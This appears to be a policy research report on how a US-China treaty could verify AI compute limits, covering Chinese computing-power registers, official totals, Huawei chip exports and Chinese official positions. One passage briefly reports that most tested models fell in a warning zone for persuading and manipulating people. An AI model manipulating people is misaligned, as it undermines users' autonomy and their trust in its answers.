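In May 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) added a technical plan, the *算力互联互通行动计划* (action plan for interconnecting computing power). For 2026, MIIT aims to have standards, identifiers and rules in place and national, regional and industry platforms running. By 2028, it wants nearly all "public" computing power to connect in a standard way. The national platform was running by March 2026, according to *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会、上海市通信管理局, 2026), a notice from two Shanghai agencies. MIIT had approved 17 regional platforms by June, according to *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (崔,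 2026).

MIIT also has a monitoring system and online marketplace, the China Computing Power Platform. It linked ten provincial platforms in August 2025 and all 31 by September 2026, according to *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (邵, 2026). The chief engineer of the ministry's research institute CAICT, He Baohong, said this made it possible to establish how much computing power the country has, according to the Xinhua report *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026). Unclear baseline figures and slow monitoring had previously been among the network's acknowledged problems. The National Data Administration runs its own platform, which monitors 1,129 facilities.

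### What the government records

Under the ministry's design for the connected platforms, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a company that wants to sell computing power through the network registers with a service centre, receives a unique identifier and files it with the national platform. The identifier encodes the owner, industry, location, type and specification. Software gateways collect operating data, which the regional platforms report upward. Provincial telecoms regulators build the identifier and monitoring systems themselves, while companies build the marketplaces.

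The coastal city of Xiamen has published a much more detailed reporting format for its own platform. 厦门市算力调度服务平台 (2025) requires each participating centre to list the brand, model and rated speed of every accelerator. Each centre must also report daily how much computing power each named customer used, split between domestic and Nvidia chips, and how busy that customer's GPUs were in each hour. Other cities may collect less.

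Data like this could help enforce a limit on training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days would appear as one customer keeping about 30,000 petaflops of chips busy day and night, unless the developer split it among several customer names. The centres sign their reports cryptographically, but that doesn't prevent a centre from signing a false report.

The broadest count was a one-off census. In spring 2025 three national agencies told local governments to survey the data centres that companies had built, were building or planned to build. Shanghai's economic commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), gave companies five days to report the status of their data centres as of midnight on 31 March. It made them responsible for the accuracy of their answers and promised to trace errors.

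| | Network identifier | 2025 census in Shanghai | Xiamen's daily reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Sellers of "public" computing power | All general and AI computing sites in the city | Centres on the city's platform |
| Chips and capacity | Type and specification | Number of chips, domestic share, total capacity | Brand, model and rated speed of each chip |
| Use | Monitored separately | Share of racks filled | Hourly, by customer |
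| Power | No | Design efficiency, share of green power | No |

新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reports that 71.4% of racks nationwide were filled in June 2026, but this is a poor measure of use because a filled rack may hold idle chips.

Energy inspections come closest to an outside check. Shanghai's 2026 inspection programme covers computing facilities of 800 standard racks or more (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026). China counts 2.5 kilowatts of equipment as one standard rack, so the threshold is about 2 megawatts, a fifth of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The inspectors check energy efficiency and are not required to count chips. Under the national manual, each company first inspects itself (工业和信息化部, *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册*, 2024).

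### Alibaba, ByteDance and the meaning of "public"

The 2025 plan covers the "public" computing power of leading companies, which seems to mean capacity they offer to others. On that reading, the network would include Alibaba's cloud business but not the servers on which ByteDance trains its own models. Neither the plan nor the platform design names either company. More than 200 providers sell through MIIT's marketplace. At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration's platform could direct work to 110 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second), about 7% of the AI computing power the agency counted nationwide, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

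Most new capacity goes to private companies. Internet firms bought 170 billion of the 253 billion yuan of AI servers sold in China in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *靠智能算力趕超！報告稱大陸算力規模位世界第二 全球佔比兩成* (2026). These firms seem in no hurry to pool their servers. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that matching work to chips across a network was a very complex problem, and that the solution was to use one's own computing power well.

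The state's share of China's computing power may rise. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, Beijing is drafting a five-year programme in which state telecoms companies would run most of the new data centres and connect scattered facilities by 2028. The $295 billion excludes spending by Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg said it was unclear how the network would work alongside their data centres.

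On paper, the census also covered private owners, since Shanghai addressed it to cloud companies as well as state operators and asked about every general or AI computing site. Beijing can therefore demand figures from private owners without connecting their chips to the national network. How fully they answered is not public.

### Reading the official totals

China's official totals for AI computing power have jumped in ways that new chips cannot explain. The total was 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to 环球网's *互联互通推动算力随需获取*. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】信通院：截至去年6月中國計算設備算力總規模佔全球約兩成* (2026) reported that CAICT counted 782 EFLOPS six months later. CAICT also put growth over the previous year at 96%, which implies about 400 EFLOPS in June 2024, more than four times the figure other officials gave for December 2024.

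A change in precision is the most likely cause. MIIT's latest total, 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, is explicitly in 16-bit operations, but Chinese officials have used several precisions at once. Shenzhen's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* sets targets for general computing in 32-bit operations, AI in 16-bit and supercomputing in 64-bit. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The table converts each total at both the 16-bit and 32-bit rates.

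| Date | Official AI total (EFLOPS) | Precision given | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | None | 0.09 million | 1.3 million |
| June 2025 | 782 | None | 0.8 million | 12 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | None | 1.6 million | 24 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16-bit | 2.2 million | 33 million |

The later rows cannot be 32-bit figures, because the whole world had only about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The first row is more likely to be 32-bit than 16-bit. The 16-bit estimate for 2026 could also be twice the true number. Chipmakers advertise doubled speeds for calculations with many zeros, and if centres added up those speeds, 2,185 EFLOPS would be only 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

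At 16 bits, the total for the end of 2025 is about 0.4 million below the 2.0 million that independent estimates suggest. This gap is close to the lower estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, which their owners had reason not to report to the government. Different counting methods could also explain it. A commercial forecast by IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, implies a 2025 figure of about 1,370 EFLOPS, 14% below the official one.

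Electricity data cannot show whether a few hundred thousand AI chips are missing, because they would hardly change the total used by China's computing centres. Those centres used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%*, an average of about 19 gigawatts. At the rate used earlier for satellite detection, 1.6 million H100-equivalents would draw 1.6 gigawatts, or perhaps twice that on less efficient Chinese chips. Ordinary servers use most of the rest.

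### From a domestic register to a treaty declaration

Few governments could meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering clusters without a system already in place, but China has the forms, identifiers and local offices. The IAEA already conducts nuclear inspections this way, by checking accounts that governments keep themselves.

The 2025 census is also useful evidence because companies filled it in before anyone had a reason to hide chips from American inspectors. Some may have overstated their share of Chinese chips, since Beijing wants data centres to use them. But under a cap the incentive would be to report fewer chips, and a declaration well below the 2025 answers would need explaining.

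Inspectors could make that comparison only if Beijing showed them the companies' census answers. Shanghai forbade companies to disclose census data to any institution or individual. China's statistics law, as quoted in 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), also bars anyone from sharing survey data that identify a respondent or using such data for anything but statistics. It is unclear whether that law covers the census. Beijing could change its rules or ask companies to report again, but new answers would lack the advantage of having been given earlier.

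The network's commercial purpose creates a subtler problem, because MIIT wants to pool chips that a treaty might keep apart. The ministry's 2025 plan includes training a single model on mixed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators. According to 崔, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering says network delays around Beijing are short enough to split one computing task between cities. If this works for large models, a limit on cluster size would have to count linked sites as one cluster. The register would at least show inspectors which sites to ask about.

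Military data centres would need a separate declaration and probably separate inspection rules, so a total declared from the existing records would be a minimum. Declarations could start most easily with the 42 AI clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators that China had completed by the end of 2025. Sites of that size are close to the smallest that satellites can find, so Washington could test whether the list was complete before relying on the entries for smaller sites.

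### What the United States could declare

The US government has no comparable register. The reports required by Biden's revoked executive order would have supplied part of one. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so a president could require such reports again without Congress. Letting foreign inspectors check them would probably take new legislation, as it did for chemical plants in 1998.

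| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Network registers, 2025 census, energy inspections | Company records, with no federal register |
| Main owners | Internet companies and state telecoms operators | A few large technology companies |
| How the state could get figures | Ministries order a count | The president or Congress requires reports |
| What outsiders can compare them with | Satellite images, Nvidia's sales records for imported chips | Satellite images, Nvidia's sales records, company disclosures |
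| Likely gaps | Military sites, smuggled chips, clusters kept for a company's own use | Military sites, small private owners |

The Chinese and US governments would both have to get most of their figures from a few large companies, so private ownership matters less than it first appears. The American companies are growing faster. Bloomberg put US technology leaders' planned AI spending for 2026 alone at $725 billion, about two and a half times the cost of Beijing's five-year programme.

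The smaller American owners are harder to list. The small or unknown owners in Epoch AI's worldwide count hold about 1.5 times as much compute as China's official total for June 2026. Nobody knows how much of that is in the United States, but even a third would be over a million H100-equivalents. Chinese negotiators could fairly point out that the US government would have trouble accounting for its own country's chips.

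If a treaty converted each chip model by an agreed factor, Xiamen's format would be a better starting point than the national totals because it lists chips by model. The format doesn't specify the precision at which each chip's speed is reported, but an inspector could look up a listed model's speed at any precision the treaty used.

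## What happens to limits if Huawei sells AI chips abroad?

A declaration of the chips inside China would leave out any Ascend chips that Huawei had sold to Egypt or Malaysia. A similar declaration by the United States would leave out far more. By the shares used earlier, third countries had about 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Nearly all of that compute comes from American-designed chips, because Huawei has exported very few chips. Washington can attach conditions to American chips through export licences, but it has much less control over what Huawei sells.

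### Offers and installed chips

Announced exports of Huawei chips can far exceed the number installed, as Malaysia shows. In May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited the speech as a reason to repeal the AI Diffusion Framework (Fortune, 2025). Teo's office soon retracted the remarks about Huawei, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company, Skyvast. Teo had also said that the first cloud ran on eight Ascends, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. But Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, reported that Huawei had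 sold no Ascends in Malaysia.

The most detailed offer since then is Huawei's August 2026 bid in Egypt. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950s for a training cloud, plus 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running models, according to 최's *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*, a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The data centre would serve military and surveillance purposes, and Huawei promised to finish it within 12 months.

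The Egyptian site would have at most about 1,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, its training cloud would need about six weeks to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, but more than eleven years to reach 10²⁶. The site would be about a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect, so inspectors would have to learn about it from the seller or the buyer.

| Place | Announcement or report | Ascends known to be installed there |
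|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 units by 2026, then retracted | Eight at most |
| Gulf states and Thailand, July 2025 | Small batches of 910Bs on offer, according to Bloomberg | None |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Huawei considering deployment | None |
| Egypt, August 2026 | Bid for 2,008 chips | None |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | Government evaluating the 910C | None |
| Thailand, Nigeria and Brazil, 2026 | New Huawei cloud services | Not disclosed |

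The Latin American entry comes from Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* describes the second Malaysian project, a government cloud budgeted at about $494 million. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to officially prefer Chinese AI chips to American ones.

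Hosted services have moved faster than chip sales. A cluster of Ascend 950DTs opened in November 2026 in Shantou, a port in southern China, to serve users in South-East Asia over undersea cables. The city says it now handles about 100 billion tokens a day, up from 100 million in April, according to IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用*. The city also reports foreign demand of 3 trillion tokens a day, but that figure is only the total that customers have registered.

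On 30 November Huawei also began renting Ascend 950 clusters to foreign customers for large workloads, including training runs of up to 40 days. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) does not give the chips' location. The location matters for a treaty because a count of chips in China would include the Shantou cluster, whoever its customers were, but not the same machines in Thailand.

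### What limits exports

Huawei cannot meet demand for its AI chips in China. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that it had no plan for a full international expansion but supplied limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong", which he did not name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The American rule of November 2026 probably adds to the shortage, because Chinese developers who lose access to Nvidia chips abroad will want Huawei's Ascend chips. A person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, one such developer, told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power, VOA reported.

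Even during a shortage, Huawei could make small sales abroad for political reasons. The 2,008 chips offered to Egypt are about 0.13% of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* describes Huawei as leading a "Beijing-backed campaign" to export Chinese technology. Beijing might think a first customer in Africa is worth slightly longer waits for Chinese buyers.

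Legal risk also discourages buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Ascends, "risks violating" American export rules. The department told users to confirm with the supplier that it had the necessary authorisations. Moving production from TSMC to SMIC does not remove the risk, since SMIC also uses American tools. A trade agreement could remove it, or buyers might decide that Washington would not punish a friendly government.

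Unfamiliar software and electricity costs are further obstacles to selling Huawei's chips abroad. Few engineers outside China know Huawei's CANN software, although DeepSeek's published code makes it easier to run DeepSeek models on Ascend chips. Huawei's large systems use a lot of power, and Tom's Hardware expects this to make them uncompetitive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD.

When the shortage ends will depend largely on the supply of memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, which Chinese customers could easily absorb. In the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, exporting a fifth of Huawei's output would send 3 million H100-equivalents abroad that year. If Beijing approved legal imports of Nvidia's H200, they could free Ascend chips for export sooner.

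### Two packages for the same customers

The American and Chinese governments now treat AI exports as foreign policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export American AI. Industry consortia would propose complete packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models and security measures, and federal agencies would help with finance and diplomacy. Three days later, in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing presented as a way for developing countries to share in AI.

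The proposed organisation was a diplomatic offer with no commitment to deliver chips. China's most widely available export is its open models, which anyone can download and run on American or Chinese hardware, so a country can use them without buying from Huawei. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* quotes another Huawei chairman, Wang Tao, promising to "offer the world a new option" with systems of linked Ascend chips.

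The American package offers far more hardware. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each allowance has the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, or 80 times Huawei's offer to Egypt.

Early in 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* listed the assumptions behind American policy. One was that Chinese orders would keep SMIC too busy for Huawei to compete abroad, so Washington could set conditions without worrying about rival offers with fewer conditions. Xu's statement suggests that SMIC and its memory suppliers are that busy. But Washington has responded even to small offers. The State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid in Egypt. In November 2026, two months after reports that Malaysia was evaluating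 Ascends, Washington offered $50 million towards the same project, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*.

### The countries in between

The November 2026 US rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets Washington add other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Huawei launched cloud services in Thailand and Brazil in 2026, so it already sells in some of the markets where American chips have become harder to get.

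Qualifying American companies do not need these licences, so the burden falls on local operators, particularly those with Chinese customers. These operators have the most reason to look for another supplier. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, in The Business Times, quotes an analyst who thinks cloud companies may start buying from several chipmakers.

Malaysia has tried to satisfy Washington while keeping the option of using Chinese chips. It told operators that use chips of 5 nanometres or below to follow the American rule, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). That covers Nvidia's recent chips but not Huawei's 7-nanometre Ascend 910C. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, though it says it still has no specific law against re-exporting chips.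 It does not make data centres name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market.

### How exports would undermine a two-party cap

A cap that covered only domestic installation would mostly change where chips are installed. Suppose a treaty limited each country to 2 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year, the cap used earlier to compare units, but did not restrict exports. Nvidia would have nearly 100 million H100-equivalents to sell in 2028 and could sell only a small part of them at home, so it would have an obvious reason to sell the rest in third countries. Huawei's expected output in 2028 would fit under the cap, but in the optimistic case it could have over 10 million H100-equivalents to sell abroad in 2030.

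If Huawei sells AI chips abroad, developers could go abroad to use them. A laboratory that had reached its computing limit at home could train its next model in Malaysia, for example. Chinese companies were already renting about a million H100-equivalents outside China at the end of 2025, and American companies build data centres in many countries.

Huawei's exports would account for little of the computing power in third countries. If these countries keep receiving 18% of the world's AI compute, they will add about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 30 times Huawei's expected output. Even Ascend chips equivalent to 3 million H100s in 2030 would be a minor addition, though they would be enough for 100 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

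A second supplier matters more for the conditions that buyers accept. If Washington required inspections in return for Nvidia chips, a buyer could go to Huawei instead, and Beijing would face the same temptation to be lenient. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Huawei's chips would cost about 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic, but no more for the same memory bandwidth. A company that wants to train large models would probably accept inspections, but a government that wants a modest surveillance system might not. That government could also value a supplier that Washington cannot order to cut it off.

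### When rival suppliers agreed on terms

Exporters of nuclear reactors faced the same problem in the 1970s. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with plants to enrich uranium and to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Both kinds of plant can produce material for nuclear weapons. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first reactor, but the US government would not let it offer those plants. France signed contracts to supply plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

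Within a few years the suppliers largely stopped competing in this way. Even the Soviet Union, the West's main adversary, joined the talks that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It already required its own reactor customers to return their spent fuel. France announced in 1976 that it would sell no more separation plants, and West Germany followed in 1977. South Korea dropped its order under American pressure, and France abandoned its contract with Pakistan in 1978, but West Germany went ahead with its contract with Brazil.

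Two hostile powers can agree on export terms while they compete over almost everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. Both wanted to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons, and they sold reactors mostly to their own allies. But the United States and China are bidding for the same customers, and they have not agreed that a model trained in a third country would endanger them both.

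Nuclear suppliers could also keep selling ordinary reactors while withholding the most dangerous equipment. AI chips are harder to separate by risk. The nearest equivalent would be to freely sell small systems for running models and attach conditions to sales of clusters large enough for training.

Joint terms would also require Washington to accept Huawei as a legitimate exporter. The US government cannot agree with Beijing on how Huawei should sell Ascend chips while warning buyers that using them may break American law. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

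### What an export clause would have to cover

| Subject | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Goods | Finished chips and servers, and the logic dies, HBM and tools for making them |
| Hosted services | Count chips where they stand, and report foreign customers who use large amounts of compute |
| Whose limit applies | Count exports against the seller's limit until the buyer's government declares them |
| Notice | Each seller gives the other side the model, serial numbers and destination |
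| Conditions on buyers | Declaration, inspection and no resale without notice |
| Minimum terms | Neither side sells on easier terms than the treaty sets |
| Chips already abroad | Both sides hand over past sales records |
| Violations | Both sides stop sales, repairs and software updates |

When a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it, used serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer who had received it in late 2025. Only Huawei and its customers could supply such a record for Ascend chips, so the treaty would have to require Beijing to obtain and share it.

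Governments would find it hardest to agree on whose limit exported chips count against. Counting them against the seller's limit would give each government a reason to monitor its foreign customers, but at the end of 2025 it would have added as many as 3.6 million H100-equivalents to the American total of 14.4 million and almost nothing to China's. Washington would prefer a separate allowance for third countries, and Beijing would want a larger share of that allowance than Huawei's current sales would justify.

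Buyers would also have to consent to inspection. Malaysia accepted American support for its cloud on condition that the infrastructure stay in Malaysian possession, custody and control. As under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, buyers would probably want something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips from both sides.

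## What do Chinese officials and experts say about compute limits and hardware controls?

Export terms, inspections and caps would all need Beijing's consent. Chinese officials have agreed with Washington that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and that each government should be able to warn the other about AI incidents, but the published results of their talks contain no limit on compute. When Chinese officials bring up compute, they mostly object to American export controls or promise developing countries more computing power. Some Chinese scientists, however, have asked governments to register large training runs.

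### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In October 2023, President Xi announced China's position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed exclusive blocs that hold back other countries' AI development. It also opposed disrupting AI supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export controls. A month later, Xi and President Biden met at Woodside, California, and agreed to start government talks on AI.

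American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Chinese foreign ministry's account supports the claim about export controls. It said that China had stated a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two sides issued no joint statement.

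Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought extreme risks seemed abstract to them because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Beijing was so detached. He says Chinese engineers follow American work closely and the heads of leading Chinese laboratories talk openly about their shortage of compute. Both men were on the American side, so their accounts don't establish what the Chinese delegation believed.

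In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the official Chinese summary includes this point. The published wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either military could still use AI to analyse early-warning data, for example, and neither agreed to let the other check its compliance.

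### Three summits in 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could break into computer systems. Before the May summit in Beijing, American officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed about AI | Where the agreement appears |
|---|---|---|
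| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Nothing specific | Separate accounts |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of results |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account |

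Chinese and US trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the summit's official results. The seventh covers the AI dialogue and the incident channel, but none of the eight mentions chips, compute or training runs.

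Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's name for the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm this in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), saying only that China valued the American position and respected the American wording.

Trump's statements about China's position are hard to reconcile. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Afterwards he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that the leaders had not spent much time on it, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If the second statement is accurate, Xi or his officials asked for some limit on American development. Xinhua's list includes no such request, and Xi's public remarks were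 about managing AI for good and keeping it under human control.

On 28 September a foreign journalist asked whether China was giving up its broad approach to AI governance for the narrower American one, which concentrates on safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report. He also said that talks with Washington were an important way to make AI benefit people widely, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. A bilateral cap on compute would fit poorly with China's preference for the UN, though the UN could endorse one later.

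Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Afterward, he announced an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major" operations, which are quite different commitments. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Global Times (2026), quoting Xinhua, reports Xi's call for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions.

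That week, China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the American rule of 16 November on renting advanced chips abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

American specialists had not expected much more. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that arms control was the wrong framework for now because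 the two sides saw the risks differently and lacked the data to negotiate it. He suggested starting with standards and guidelines.

### What Beijing's own policies say about compute

In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that officials should concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software. He discussed the dangers of AI separately, calling for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not suggest that limiting chips could reduce those dangers.

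Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the government published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*. The 13-point plan calls for more computing centres and clean power, common standards for computing power, and help for countries in the global South that want to build AI. It also proposes risk assessments, graded safety rules, testing and sharing information about threats. Premier Li Qiang complained at the same conference about the short supply of AI chips and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

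The common standards are the part of the plan a treaty could use most easily. A shared way of measuring computing power would settle some disputes about units, but the plan lists it under infrastructure, as a way to help data centres work together.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024 by a national standards committee called TC260, comes closer to compute limits. It proposes that developers register AI systems used in particular industries and those whose computing and reasoning capacity passes "a certain threshold", which it does not specify. It also lists foreign export restrictions on chips, software and tools as a risk to China's AI supply chain, so it treats a national shortage of compute as a safety problem separate from high compute in a single system.

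In version 2.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, TC260 paid more attention to the risk that humans lose control of AI. It proposed grading risks on five levels according to how people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. Compute might serve as evidence of capability or scale of deployment, but it is not a separate grading factor.

Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that Beijing was also weighing export controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and chip designs. These controls would keep Chinese technology in China without limiting how much compute Chinese companies use.

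### Thresholds in Chinese rules and proposals

China regulates AI heavily, and many of its rules have numerical thresholds, but these generally concern users, data or answers rather than computing power. The table compares the main examples.

| Text | Status | What triggers extra duties or restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | In force | Services for the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
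| TC260's security requirements for generative AI (2024) | Technical document | Tests of training data and of a model's answers |
| Scholars' draft AI law (March 2024) | Academic proposal | Several criteria, one of which is a level of compute, parameters or users that the state would set |
| Model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Academic proposal | Activities on a "negative list", which would need a licence |
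| Draft rules on human-like AI services (December 2025) | Draft for comment | 1 million registered users or 100,000 active users a month |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) | Voluntary | Dangerous capabilities, judged together with who might use them and where |

TC260's security requirements show that Chinese regulators can set precise numerical standards when they choose to. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

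Of the texts in the table, only the scholars' draft uses compute as a trigger for stricter duties. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led work on the draft, which would class some general-purpose models as "critical AI" once they reached a level of compute, parameters or use that the government would choose. The EU's law takes a similar approach but specifies a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

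Regulators may have chosen triggers other than compute because their early rules on algorithms and generated text dealt with what the public would see, and a small model can produce a forbidden answer as easily as a large one. They could still add a compute threshold without setting up many new administrative systems, since local registers already include data on chips.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* deals more directly with the dangers that worry treaty proponents. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, wrote it together. It sets "red lines", which a developer must not cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

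The laboratory then tested a range of recent models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. Developers can run such tests only once a model exists, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts. The two could work together, with compute used to decide which models need testing first.

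### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The United States had agreed weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume selling the chip in China. The CAC based its concerns on calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to carry location tracking before export, and on statements by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents.

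Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer wrote that they also had no kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. The CAC published no technical findings, so its summons is not evidence that the H20 had a hidden function. But it was reasonable to worry that an American chip could have one, since researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s.

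State media went further than the regulator. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how it could trust Nvidia. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and reminded buyers that they could refuse it. According to Bloomberg, officials then discouraged Chinese companies from using the chip, especially for government work.

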